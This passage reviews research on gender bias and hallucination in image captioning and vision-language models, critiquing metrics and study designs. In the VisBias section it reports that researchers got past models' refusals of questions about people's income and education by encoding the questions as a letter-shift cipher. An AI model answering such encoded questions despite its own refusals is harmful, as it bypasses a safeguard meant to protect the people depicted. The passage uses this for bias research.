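The 2022 study covered only short captions. The 2024 study compared COCO's short human captions with three kinds of enriched caption for the same photographs:

- CapsFusion: a captioning model describes the picture, and ChatGPT merges the result with the human caption.
- FuseCap: several vision models, such as object detectors, extract details, and ChatGPT adds these to the human caption.
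- ShareGPT4V: GPT-4 with image input writes a long description.

Hirota and colleagues then trained the captioning model BLIP on each set and tested the four resulting models on new photographs. Besides LIC and CHAIR, they measured recall, the average share of the objects in a photograph that its caption mentions. They also measured recall disparity. For each of $m$ object types, they took the difference between recall in photographs of men and of women, ignored its sign, and averaged the results:

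$$\text{Recall disparity}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\text{Recall}_{\text{man},j}-\text{Recall}_{\text{woman},j}\right|.$$

If captions mention 60 percent of the umbrellas in photographs of men and 50 percent of those in photographs of women, umbrellas contribute 10 points. In the table, length is the average number of tokens, and all other figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Captions | Length | Recall | LIC | Recall disparity | CHAIR (captions) | CHAIR (objects) |
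|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 11.3 | 42.6 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 20.7 | 5.7 |
| BLIP trained on human captions | 10.9 | 45.7 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| BLIP trained on CapsFusion | 15.3 | 48.0 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| BLIP trained on FuseCap | 42.0 | 56.9 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 13.2 | 6.3 |
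| BLIP trained on ShareGPT4V | 153.8 | 56.3 | 14.3 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 6.9 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions contain more gender bias and more hallucination. They support the claim about bias with a correlation between recall and LIC across the four sets of captions. The $R^2$ is 0.99, and a value of 1 would mean that the four points lie exactly on a straight line.

The zeros in the top row result from how the scores are calculated. LIC subtracts the human captions' score, so the human captions themselves always get zero. CHAIR uses the human captions to determine what is in the picture, so it cannot find errors in them. Van Miltenburg's examples of invented bosses and mothers show that human captions do contain stereotypes, but neither score can detect them here.

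The correlation rests on only four points, which form two pairs. Human captions and CapsFusion have low recall and low LIC, while FuseCap and ShareGPT4V have high values for both. A straight line will fit two tight pairs well whatever the reason for the gap between them. If descriptiveness is measured by length instead of recall, $R^2$ drops to about 0.64, because FuseCap captions are a quarter as long as those from ShareGPT4V but score nearly as high on LIC. The reported $R^2$ between recall and the share of captions with an invented object is 0.80. Four points with no underlying relationship would show a correlation at least that strong about 11 percent of the time. The sets also come from different models, so the source of the captions may matter more than the amount of detail.

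Longer captions account for part of the rise in hallucination. ShareGPT4V captions are almost six times as likely as CapsFusion captions to contain an invented object, but their error rate per object mentioned is only 2.6 times as high.

Recall disparity is also hard to interpret as a measure of stereotyping. Human captions showed almost no gender difference for handbags, while ShareGPT4V mentioned them much more often in photographs of men, the opposite of the stereotype. A handbag may seem more worth mentioning beside a man, or it may be easier to see in those photographs. Recall measures only whether captions mention objects that are present, so an invented handbag has no effect on it. And because the formula ignores which gender has the higher recall, random differences add to the total instead of cancelling out. If every object appeared in ten photographs of men and ten of women, and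 captions had a 50% chance of mentioning it in each, recall disparity would still average about 18 points.

The lower half of the table is a fairer comparison, since BLIP trained on human captions does not automatically score zero. Its LIC was 5.5, compared with 17.3 after training on FuseCap and 14.3 after training on ShareGPT4V. These two models also had about twice the error rate per object. Training on the more detailed captions therefore led to captions that mentioned more nonexistent objects and revealed more about gender. It is unclear how much of the increase in gender information comes from accurate details about clothes and hair.

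The study's claim that trained models amplify the faults of enriched captions has less support. Its headline figure for hallucination, a 59.5 percent increase, matches the average relative rise in errors per object for the three enriched sets. These rises were 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points, smaller than the rise from 0 to 3.1 percent for the model trained on human captions. For ShareGPT4V, LIC, a measure of gender bias, fell after training.

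### Counting invented dresses

To find out whether a chatbot invents different clothes for women and men, a tester needs to know what each person is wearing. For every photograph, annotators who have not read the descriptions mark each garment on a fixed list as present, absent or impossible to determine. The last option matters for portraits that end at the waist, where annotators cannot tell whether someone is wearing a skirt or trousers. The tester then compares the garments in each description with these marks.

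The following numbers are invented for illustration. A chatbot describes photographs of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, all visible from head to foot.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People photographed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People wearing a dress | 300 | 5 |
| Dresses reported | 328 | 7 |
| Correct reports | 293 | 4 |
| Invented dresses | 35 | 3 |
| Missed dresses | 7 | 1 |

The simplest comparison is how often the chatbot mentions a dress, which it does for 32.8 percent of women and 0.7 percent of men, a gap of 32.1 points. Most of this gap reflects what people in the photographs are wearing, because a chatbot that made no mistakes would still have a gap of 29.5 points. The 2.6-point difference between the two gaps is also misleading, because the seven dresses that the chatbot missed on women cancel out some of those it invented.

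The relevant comparison covers only people who are not wearing a dress:

$$\frac{35}{1000-300}=5.0\%\ \text{of women}, \qquad \frac{3}{1000-5}\approx 0.3\%\ \text{of men}.$$

Among people not wearing a dress, women are about 17 times as likely as men to be described as wearing one. Of the two comparisons, only this one measures a stereotype, because differences in what women and men actually wear do not affect it. The counts are large enough for a clear result, with exact 95 percent confidence intervals for the rate of invented dresses of about 3.5 to 6.9 percent for women and 0.1 to 0.9 percent for men.

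$\text{CHAIR}_i$ would be misleading here because it divides invented objects by all objects mentioned. For dresses, that would give 35/328 (11 percent) for women and 3/7 (43 percent) for men, so the chatbot would seem to treat men worse. The figure for men is high only because so few men wear dresses that there are few correct mentions to offset the three errors.

Clothing, rather than gender, could still explain the result of this comparison. Some of the 700 women may be wearing long tunics, which are easier to mistake for dresses than a shirt and trousers are. The tester should therefore also compare women and men in similar garments. It also helps to count misnamed tunics separately from invented dresses.

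### Typical details in place of visible ones

Researchers have not yet settled how often current models make this kind of error. Xiang and colleagues found a small gap in gender words, but that is weak evidence about clothing, since results can differ even between two tests of gender words. One of their models, Phi-3.5-vision, had almost equal error rates for men and women in captions, but when it had to choose between "his" and "her" for people at work, its error rate was 13 points higher for men.

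There is more evidence that models tend to report what is typical of a thing when the picture shows something else, which could lead them to invent clothes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a bird a third leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They asked five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the legs or stripes. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17 percent, and 76 percent of their answers gave the typical number. The newer GPT-5 and Grok 4 behaved similarly.

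When Vo and colleagues removed the background, average accuracy rose to 38 percent and the share of typical answers fell to 35 percent. The share of other wrong answers grew from about 7 percent to 27 percent, so the models often replaced the typical answer with a different mistake. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little.

These percentages do not apply to clothing. Nearly every bird has two legs, but many women in photographs are not wearing dresses, so the prior for a dress is much weaker. A tester can still use the method of Vo and colleagues, who recorded which wrong answer a model gave as well as whether it was wrong. For clothing, this means recording how often a wrongly named garment is the one the stereotype predicts.

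In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested more recent open models on attributes other than number. They edited 639 real photographs to give an object an unexpected feature, such as a squirrel with quills instead of fur, and asked twelve questions about each photograph. The models answered 35 to 56 percent of the questions correctly without step-by-step reasoning. Most improved when they reasoned step by step, and the best reached 63 percent.

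A language model then sorted the wrong answers by their accompanying reasoning. In about half, the tested model stated common knowledge without examining the picture. In another third, it identified the object but gave it its usual feature, which Zhou and colleagues call "common attribute projection". Calling a woman's tunic a dress would be an example. In 13 percent, it mentioned the unusual feature and then explained it away. These shares are only a rough guide, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

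A separate *ReactBench* task comes closer to testing for invented objects. Zhou and colleagues removed one of two things that usually appear together, such as the wheels of a skateboard, and asked about the missing one. Accuracy without step-by-step reasoning ranged from 29 to 65 percent. A tester could adapt this by removing the tie from photographs of men in suits and checking whether the descriptions still mention one.

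In the task with unusual features, the models were most accurate when the question began by stating what is normal, answering 78 percent correctly, compared with 68 percent for direct questions. The reminder seems to have alerted them to a possible trick. A question such as "Women often wear dresses. Is this woman wearing one?" could make a chatbot look more reliable than it is when a user just asks for a description.

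A model may report the typical feature because it received too little detail about that part of the image, not because a prior overrode clear visual evidence. *BaseRSI* (2026) describes a model that miscounted the legs of an altered bird when they took up only 16 visual tokens, but correctly answered three in every run when they took up 280. A tester can check for this by cropping the photograph to the garment, or enlarging it, and asking again.

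Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, argue that priors are not the main cause of wrong attributes. They asked three models questions such as whether a jacket is leather, once with the photograph and once with a blank grey image. A model's preference for "yes" with the blank image was only weakly correlated with its false "yes" answers about the photograph (0.07 to 0.18), while its preference with the photograph was strongly correlated with them (0.76 to 0.84).

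The strong correlation is nearly automatic, because a model answers "yes" exactly when it prefers "yes" with the photograph in view. The weak correlation is more informative, but only about priors that a blank image can trigger. A prior that links women with dresses may take effect only after the model has identified the person as a woman, and the blank grey image shows no one. Neither this study nor those by Vo and Zhou and their colleagues compared invented clothes for women and men, a comparison the dress count above would provide.

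### Errors in the reference labels

All these counts depend on correct labels, and labels can be wrong more often for one gender. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) examined how well three models recognised 408 types of object in photographs of women and men from Visual Genome, a large labelled collection. The models recognised neckties better in photographs of men. When Hall and colleagues looked at the photographs, they found that annotators had also used the label "necktie" for halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck.

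In a hypothetical example, 100 women have the label "necktie", but 40 of them are wearing swimsuits whose straps were mistaken for ties. A model that recognised only real ties, and never missed one, would find them on 60 of these women and on all the men with the same label. The 40-point gap would look like a stereotype about who wears ties, even though the model had made no mistakes, while a model that also mistook the straps for ties would get a perfect score.

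A wrong label affects all models in the same direction, so comparing several models does not solve the problem. Averaging over many garments can hide the error. In the study by Hall and colleagues, the overall gap between women and men was small even though the gaps for individual objects were large and ran in both directions. Separate results for each garment make it easier to notice a suspicious result and look at the photographs behind it.

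Label errors can also make a model seem to invent far more than it does. Zhang and colleagues found that one model answered "yes" for 45.5 percent of the objects labelled as not steel, which counted as errors. When they inspected these 20 objects, 18 were visibly metallic, and not counting those as errors lowered the rate to 4.5 percent. The same check for leather left the error rate unchanged at 26 percent.

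A tester should therefore look again at every photograph where the description and the label disagree. The tester should also check a random sample of the photographs where they agree, because both can contain the same error, such as calling a swimsuit a "necktie".

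## Testing which jobs and roles are given to women and men

Most tests of job stereotypes tell the model the person's job and check which gender word it picks. The answer is easy to score if viewers agree on the person's perceived gender. Fewer tests show the model a person and check which job it names, although this is the task in which a model might wrongly call a woman in a hospital tunic "probably a nurse". Someone's job is often unclear from a photograph, so these tests have to compare the answers for women and men.

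### "His" or "her" for people at work

For *VisoGender* (2023), Hall, Abrantes and colleagues collected 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations and labelled their perceived gender. Each occupation has ten photographs of a worker alone, five of women and five of men. Another twenty show the worker with a second person, such as a doctor with a patient, and include five for each combination of genders.

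To test a captioning model, the researchers supplied a photograph and the start of a caption, such as "An image of a doctor and". They compared the probabilities of "her" and "his" as the next word and took the more probable one as the model's choice. For each occupation $o$, they calculated the share of correct pronouns for men, $RA_m(o)$, and for women, $RA_f(o)$. The gap between them is positive if the model is more accurate for men:

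$$\Delta(o)=RA_m(o)-RA_f(o).$$

They tested two captioning models, BLIP-2 and GIT, and six CLIP-type models, which score how well a given caption matches a picture instead of writing one. The table shows accuracy as a percentage, averaged across women and men, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Worker alone: accuracy, gap | Two people, same gender: accuracy, gap | Two people, different genders: accuracy, gap |
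|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 92, −9 | 93, +6 | 60, +9 |
| GIT | 96, −7 | 97, −7 | 48, −47 |
| CLIP | 92, −14 | 79, −18 | 36, −35 |

All three models did well when the worker was alone, and they were somewhat more accurate for women. When a second person of a different gender was present, the models also had to identify which person was the worker. BLIP-2's accuracy then dropped to 60 percent, and the other two models fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

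GIT's large gap in the last column has little to do with jobs and mostly reflects a general tendency to choose "her" in these pictures. An average of 48 percent and a gap of −47 points mean that GIT was right for about 72 percent of the women at work and 25 percent of the men. It therefore chose "her" about three quarters of the time whether the worker was a woman or a man, showing that it had hardly connected the pronoun with the worker.

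A job stereotype should instead produce accuracy gaps between women and men that vary by occupation. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues compared the gap in each occupation with the share of its US workers who are men. BLIP-2 was more accurate for men in occupations with few women, such as engineering, and more accurate for women in occupations with many women. CLIP showed no such pattern. The trend across all 23 occupations is more reliable than the result for any one of them, because a single mistake on the photos of a woman engineer alone changes the accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points.

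The collection probably understates the problem because the jobs with the strongest stereotypes are the most likely to be missing. The researchers left out occupations for which they could not find enough photographs of both genders. For example, they could not find five suitable pictures of a woman plumber with a male client.

### Who performs the action

When a man and a woman appear together, a model can recognise both people and the activity but attribute the activity to the wrong person. *GABInsight* (Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues, 2024) calls the tendency to choose the person of the expected gender "gender-activity binding bias". Photographs of unexpected combinations of gender and activity are scarce, so the researchers used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make about 5,500 pictures. Some show one person performing the activity alone, and others also include a person of the other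 gender who is not taking part.

The study tested twelve models that match captions to pictures, as CLIP does. For each picture of two people, the model chose between two captions. One described a man performing an activity with a woman in the scene, and the other reversed their roles.

With only one person in the picture, the models chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, whether or not that person was of the expected gender. With two people, average accuracy was just over 60 percent when the person of the expected gender was performing the activity and just under 50 percent when the other person was, an average difference of 13.2 points.

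Abdollahi and colleagues also report a larger drop in accuracy, of 33.2 points, when a person of the expected gender is added to a picture of someone of the unexpected gender. Most of this drop reflects a harder task, since accuracy also fell by almost 20 points for people of the expected gender when a second person was present. With only one person in the picture, a model can answer by recognising that person's gender, without linking it to the activity.

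Accuracy for the two-person pictures averaged only about 55 percent, so the models could barely identify who was doing what. A prior has the most influence when a model gets so little information from the picture. A chatbot that reliably identifies the person holding the spanner could have the same prior and make far fewer mistakes. A tester can check how reliable a chatbot is by showing it pictures of a man and a woman, with each doing the activity in half of them, and asking who is doing it.

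Some of the preference already appears in how the models process text. For the stereotyped activities, a sentence of the form "a person is [activity]" was closer to the version with the expected gender in 59 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. However, the researchers chose activities that another language model strongly associated with one gender, so they were likely to find this link.

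Models sometimes give the woman the more important role. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), Xu and Wang gave six models a generated picture of two people and asked for a story about a man and a woman with a stated relationship, such as teammates in a programming contest. Other language models then judged the stories. In GPT-4o's stories where the characters differed in status, the woman had the higher status in about 57 or 63 percent, depending on the judge. All six models also made the woman the main character more often than the man. The researchers chose pictures that did not reveal the relationship, so the results show a tendency in how the models write fiction, not mistakes about an image.

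### Job words in open descriptions

*VisBias* (2025), by Huang, Qin and colleagues, comes closer to ordinary chatbot use because it includes open-ended descriptions. The researchers searched Google Images for basketball players, nurses, firefighters, chief executives, cooks, doctors and lawyers, and selected photographs of 50 women and 50 men for each job, divided equally among five racial and ethnic groups. GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2, LLaVA 1.6 and the image generator Midjourney, which can also describe pictures, each described every photograph 16 times.

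Huang and colleagues then used a statistical test to find words significantly more frequent in descriptions of one gender. Many concerned appearance, such as "blouse" and "hair" for women and "tie" and "beard" for men. They also report that the models used "nurse" mainly for women and "doctor" mainly for men. The photographs showed equal numbers of women and men in each job, so a larger number of male doctors cannot explain this difference.

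The published word lists include gendered job titles for some models but not others. "Doctor" is associated with men for Gemini and LLaVA, and "nurse" or "nurses" with women for Midjourney and LLaVA. The lists for GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 contain no job titles, but they have only about ten words per gender, so they may omit smaller differences.

Overall word counts also cannot show why "nurse" appears more often for women. A model may be calling female doctors nurses or male nurses doctors, or it may just mention the job more often when the nurse is a woman, which involves no false statement. A tester can distinguish these cases by counting each job word separately for the photographs of doctors and of nurses. The 16 descriptions of one photograph will often share the same mistake, so the sample for each job is 50 women and 50 men, however many descriptions the models write.

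Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) tested more directly whether gender affects the choice of job. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, they showed five small open models 420 cropped photographs of faces, and the models had to choose one of 32 labels for each "despite the limited context". The models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "business owner" and "criminal" more often for men.

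The explanations for these choices were inconsistent. One model gave a smile as evidence both that a man was an engineer and that a woman was a homemaker. Asking for an explanation reduced some of the differences but did not remove them.

Desai and colleagues argue that any association must come from the model itself because the photographs show only faces. But some of the photographs show clothing, and one explanation for "homemaker" cited a pink shirt and hat. Perceived gender could therefore have affected the choice directly or through the clothes. Making a model choose from a list also cannot show how often it would mention a job without being asked.

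### Direct questions and filled-in forms

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini direct questions about the income, education, politics and religion of the people in the same 700 photographs. The models refused at least 98.8 percent of the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers counted a refusal as unbiased. The researchers then encoded the questions by replacing each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. GPT-4o still refused, but GPT-4V and Gemini answered, and both tended to choose higher levels of education for men. Gemini also chose higher incomes for men.

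Another set of questions compared two people with the same job, for example by asking whether the first earned more than the second. The researchers also asked each question in reverse, so a model with a consistent opinion had to switch between "yes" and "no". Gemini switched its answer for 7 percent of the pairs when the question was about income, and for 30 percent when the question was encoded. GPT-4o never switched with ordinary questions. The study counts any such judgement as bias, whichever person it favours, so these figures do not show a preference for men.

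The form-filling task was less direct. The researchers created a personal information form with 20 entries, including gender, occupation and hobbies, and filled in five at random. They then gave the model an image of the form and asked it to guess the rest. Because the image contained only text, the task tested the model's assumptions about people without showing it a person.

To measure how strongly one entry affected another, they compared the overall distribution of answers, $P$, with the distribution among forms that had a particular entry, $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the two are the same and grows as they move apart:

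$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose a model writes "nurse" on 20 percent of all forms but on 50 percent of those marked "female", while the other jobs keep their relative shares. The divergence is then

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}\approx 0.19.$$

The researchers examined only pairs of entries with a divergence of at least 1, so they would have missed even this large effect. On the other hand, each model filled in only 400 forms, and the analysis kept every entry that occurred on at least two forms. A distribution based on two or three forms can differ greatly from the average by chance. Human raters then judged which of the 370 remaining pairs were socially biased. Their ratings separate stereotypes from reasonable inferences, such as that a child is unmarried, but they cannot remove chance results.

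Huang and colleagues conclude that the models showed modest bias on direct questions and more on indirect tasks. The comparison is uncertain because each task has its own score and refusals count as unbiased. For jobs, only Gemini clearly fits the pattern, since it refused nearly all the direct multiple-choice questions but still used "doctor" more often for men.

### When the picture does not show gender

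In all the photographs above, the person looked like either a woman or a man. In a gender-ambiguous image, such as one of a firefighter in full protective gear, viewers can't tell. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of people whose faces were missing or hidden, with 60 for each of 15 occupations. A human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender.

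Researchers tested four open models with two prompts. The open-ended prompt was "Describe what this person is doing". The forced-choice prompt, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", allowed only a one-word answer.

With the open-ended prompt, three of the models almost always avoided gender words, but LLaVA called 80 percent of the delivery drivers and 57 percent of the cleaners men. The forced-choice question gave very different results. The table shows the percentage of "male" answers from each model and the percentage of workers in each job who are women according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

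| Occupation | Women in US job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Delivery driver | 7.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chef | 26.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49.4 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
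| Waiter | 69.8 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Librarian | 84.9 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Make-up artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The models called hairdressers male in 88 to 97 percent of the pictures, although 92 percent of US hairdressers are women. Make-up artist was the only job that all four models mostly labeled "female". When Qwen2-VL had to explain its guess about one florist, it answered "male" but wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and that the job is not gender-specific.

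Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret the neutral descriptions as hiding a bias, but a model's forced guess does not necessarily predict what it would write if it did mention gender. In its open descriptions of hairdressers, LLaVA called the person a woman 27 percent of the time and a man 8 percent of the time. When forced to choose, it answered "male" for 97 percent of the same pictures.

The wording of both prompts may also matter. "Describe what this person is doing" uses a neutral noun and asks about the activity, so it does little to prompt a mention of gender. The forced-choice question always lists "male" first, which would raise the number of "male" answers from a model that favours the first option. A tester should also try the question with the order reversed and with "cannot tell" as an option, and ask for a description of the person's appearance. Answers to open-ended prompts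 show what users are likely to read, so a tester should report them separately from forced guesses.

### Gender associations inside the model

To find out whether the models associated the pictures with women before answering "male", Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed the Latent Association Leaning Score, or LALS. A vision-language model processes visual tokens in a series of steps called layers, and each layer changes the tokens' vectors. LALS measures whether these vectors are closer to words for women or words for men:

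1. The researchers make a list of 21 female words, such as "woman" and "mother", and a list of 21 male words, and obtain the model's vector for each word.
2. They take the vector of one visual token at one layer and convert it into a form that they can compare with the word vectors, using the LatentLens method.
3. They find the 20 words whose vectors point in the most similar direction. Each female word counts as +1 and each male word as −1, and the average is the token's score.
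4. They average the scores of the 5 percent of tokens with the strongest leaning in either direction, which gives a score for the whole picture at that layer.

For token $t$ at layer $\ell$, with $N_k(t,\ell)$ as the set of the $k$ nearest words and $g_i$ as the value of word $i$, the score is

$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(t,\ell)} g_i.$$

If 14 of the 20 nearest words are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. In a picture with 1,000 visual tokens, the 50 strongest scores determine the result.

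Several checks suggest that LALS measures something related to gender. LALS was close to zero for pictures without people, and adding a man or a woman to a kitchen scene moved the score in the expected direction. Randomly reassigning the words to the two lists removed 98 percent of the signal.

For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and make-up artists, it leaned female, peaked about 70 to 80 percent of the way through the network and then declined somewhat. Hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers also had female scores in the middle layers, but these dropped sharply towards the end and in several cases became male. The drop was smaller in LLaVA. No occupation with a male score in the middle layers got mostly "female" answers.

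A version of Qwen2-VL that had not yet been trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The training therefore did not create the pattern, though it may have strengthened it. When the researchers gave the instruction-trained model the names of occupations without pictures, the female associations grew stronger towards the last layers instead of fading.

A score inside the network could be a by-product with no effect on the answer, so the researchers also changed the vectors directly. They calculated the average difference between the female and male word vectors and scaled it to length one, which gave a direction $d$. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they then removed the part of each visual token's vector $h$ that lay along this direction:

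$$h' = h-(h\cdot d)\,d.$$

The share of people the model called female fell from 65 to 30 percent for nurses and from 60 to 40 percent for preschool teachers. Each occupation had only 20 pictures, so the drop for preschool teachers amounts to four pictures. In a separate test, adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers across three occupations from about 22 to 100 percent, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

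These tests are good evidence that gender associations in the middle layers influence the answer, but they do not show that the later decline causes the models to answer "male". When the researchers added the female direction in the late layers, the answers did not change. The model may by then have already passed the relevant information from the visual tokens to the tokens it uses for the answer, so a decline in the visual tokens would no longer matter. However, the late-layer test is not decisive, because the vectors there are several times larger and the same addition changes them proportionally less.

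### Blue and pink clothing

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tested how clothing affects the score by changing the colour of construction workers' hats and nurses' scrubs while keeping the pose and scene the same. The male score for construction workers was roughly half as high with a pink hat as with a blue one, though it still leaned male. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female score for nurses.

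This is clearer evidence than a comparison of different people in different clothes, because only the colour changed. It shows that a model can associate a garment with gender even if the person's face and body reveal nothing. However, the researchers measured the effect on one model's internal score and did not report whether the colour changed its answers or descriptions. A tester could check this by giving a chatbot the same pairs of pictures.

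### Whether the ambiguous figures look male

The generated pictures may not be as ambiguous as intended. A figure without a face still has a build and clothes, and an image generator may give hairdressers a typically male build. The models would then be at least partly describing what the pictures show.

Other image generators tend to draw men. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that named a job but no gender. Software classified 76 percent of the people as men. For hair stylists, the share was 52 to 70 percent, depending on the version. According to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt named just the occupation. Neither study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its faceless figures could also skew male.

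The results for pilots also suggest that something in the pictures besides the job affects the answers. Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 37 percent of the pilots and only 12 percent of the hairdressers, which fits neither a stereotype nor employment statistics. Differences in the figures' build, hair or uniform could explain this.

Human viewers may not be neutral judges of such figures. In *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, Brielmann, Gaetano and Stolarova (2015) showed 228 students drawings of adults with short hair, wide trousers and T-shirts. The students could answer "male", "female" or "I don't know". They called most of the figures male and chose "I don't know" 6 to 8 percent of the time. They answered "female" more often when the same adult appeared next to a child. *Converging Evidence of Ubiquitous Male Bias in Human Sex Perception* reports a similar tendency to see silhouettes of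 hands and faces as male.

One annotator's approval is weak evidence that a picture is ambiguous. A tester should ask several people the same forced-choice question as the model, about the same pictures. If people answer "male" for 90 percent of the hairdressers whose faces aren't visible, a model that does the same either responds to the same visual cues or shares their default. Only a larger share of "male" answers from the model would show that its male default is stronger than people's.

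To check whether using generated pictures had caused the result, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared them with real photographs of construction workers and nurses, ten per condition. LALS changed similarly across the layers for both kinds of image, with a correlation of 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, though the correlation for nurses could be due to chance. The photographs of nurses also included doctors. More importantly, the comparison did not cover hairdressers, florists or any other job where the internal score leaned female and the answers were mostly "male".

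All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The much larger models behind current chatbots may answer differently when forced to guess, so the percentages are better treated as a reason to run the test on today's systems than as an estimate of their results.

### Do the guesses follow employment statistics?

Guessing the more common gender in a job when a picture is unclear gives the best overall accuracy, and such guesses are often defended as reflecting the real world. But the mistakes all affect the same group. If the people in the pictures matched the US workforce, a model that called every hairdresser a woman would be right 92 percent of the time. Among 1,000 hairdressers, it would mislabel all 80 men and none of the 920 women, whereas a neutral word would be correct for everyone.

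The models' actual answers do not fit the defence. Suppose again that the people match the workforce, and that the answers are unrelated to each person's gender because the picture does not show it. If a share $p$ of the workers are women and the model answers "female" for a share $f$ of the pictures, it is right with probability

$$fp+(1-f)(1-p).$$

For hairdressers, the share of women, $p$, is 0.92. Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 12 percent of them, so it would be right about 18 percent of the time. LLaVA answered "female" for 3 percent, so it would be right about 11 percent of the time.

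Choosing the more common gender in each job would be right for an average of 85 percent of people across the 15 occupations. By the same calculation, Qwen2-VL's answers would be right for 57 percent and LLaVA's for 50 percent, while always answering "male" would be right for 42 percent. Women make up an average of 58 percent of workers in these jobs, but the four models answered "female" for only 12 to 24 percent of the pictures.

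The models' answers varied somewhat with the job. For Qwen2-VL, the correlation between the share of "female" answers and the share of women in the job is about 0.55. The models were more likely to answer "female" for nurses and make-up artists than for firefighters, but their strong default to "male" outweighed this for most jobs done mainly by women.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that a text-only language model assumed a higher share of women than US statistics show for nearly all of 84 occupations. The male default for pictures is therefore less likely to come simply from what the models learned about jobs from text, though the study used a different model.

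It is not always clear which statistic applies. Gupta and Brown point out that about 29 percent of US janitors and building cleaners are women, compared with about 89 percent of maids and housekeeping cleaners. If the generated "maid or cleaner" is mopping an office corridor, "male" is a reasonable guess under the first figure but a poor one under the second. US figures may also be wrong for a photograph taken elsewhere, and the people in online photographs may not reflect any country's workforce.

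When the person's gender is visible, the defence no longer applies to gender words, because the picture is better evidence than an average. It could still apply to guesses about jobs. Suppose a hospital employs 300 nurses, of whom 261 are women, and 100 doctors, of whom 40 are women. Calling every woman a nurse and every man a doctor would be right for 321 of the 400 people, or 80 percent. Calling everyone a nurse would be right for 75 percent, so using gender adds only five percentage points. It would also mislabel every female doctor as a nurse and every male nurse as a doctor, whereas "hospital worker" would be correct for all 400 people.

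## Measuring how much backgrounds and objects affect the result

A chatbot that ignores gender can still call more women than men nurses if more of the women are photographed in hospitals. Suppose it describes ordinary photographs of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 400 of the women but only 100 of the men are standing in hospital corridors. If it writes "nurse" for half of the people in corridors and for 5 percent of everyone else, it will use the word for 200 + 30 = 230 women and 50 + 45 = 95 men. The resulting rates, 23 percent for women and 9.5 percent for men, could be mistaken for evidence of a gender stereotype.

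The corridor is a confound, meaning something that differs between the photographs of women and of men and could itself cause the difference in descriptions. Choosing equal numbers of women and men does not remove confounds. VisBias did this, but took its photographs from an image search, which may show female and male doctors in different places and clothes.

### Two paths from gender to the output

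*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways gender can be linked to a model's output. On the direct path, the model takes the person to be a woman, which makes it more likely to write "nurse". On the indirect path, photographs of women more often contain a certain background, object or colour, and the model responds to that. Comparing the outputs for women and men measures both paths together.

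The link between gender and background can have many causes, including where people work, how photographers pose them and which pictures a researcher collected. Whatever the cause, a link within the test photographs is enough to distort the comparison.

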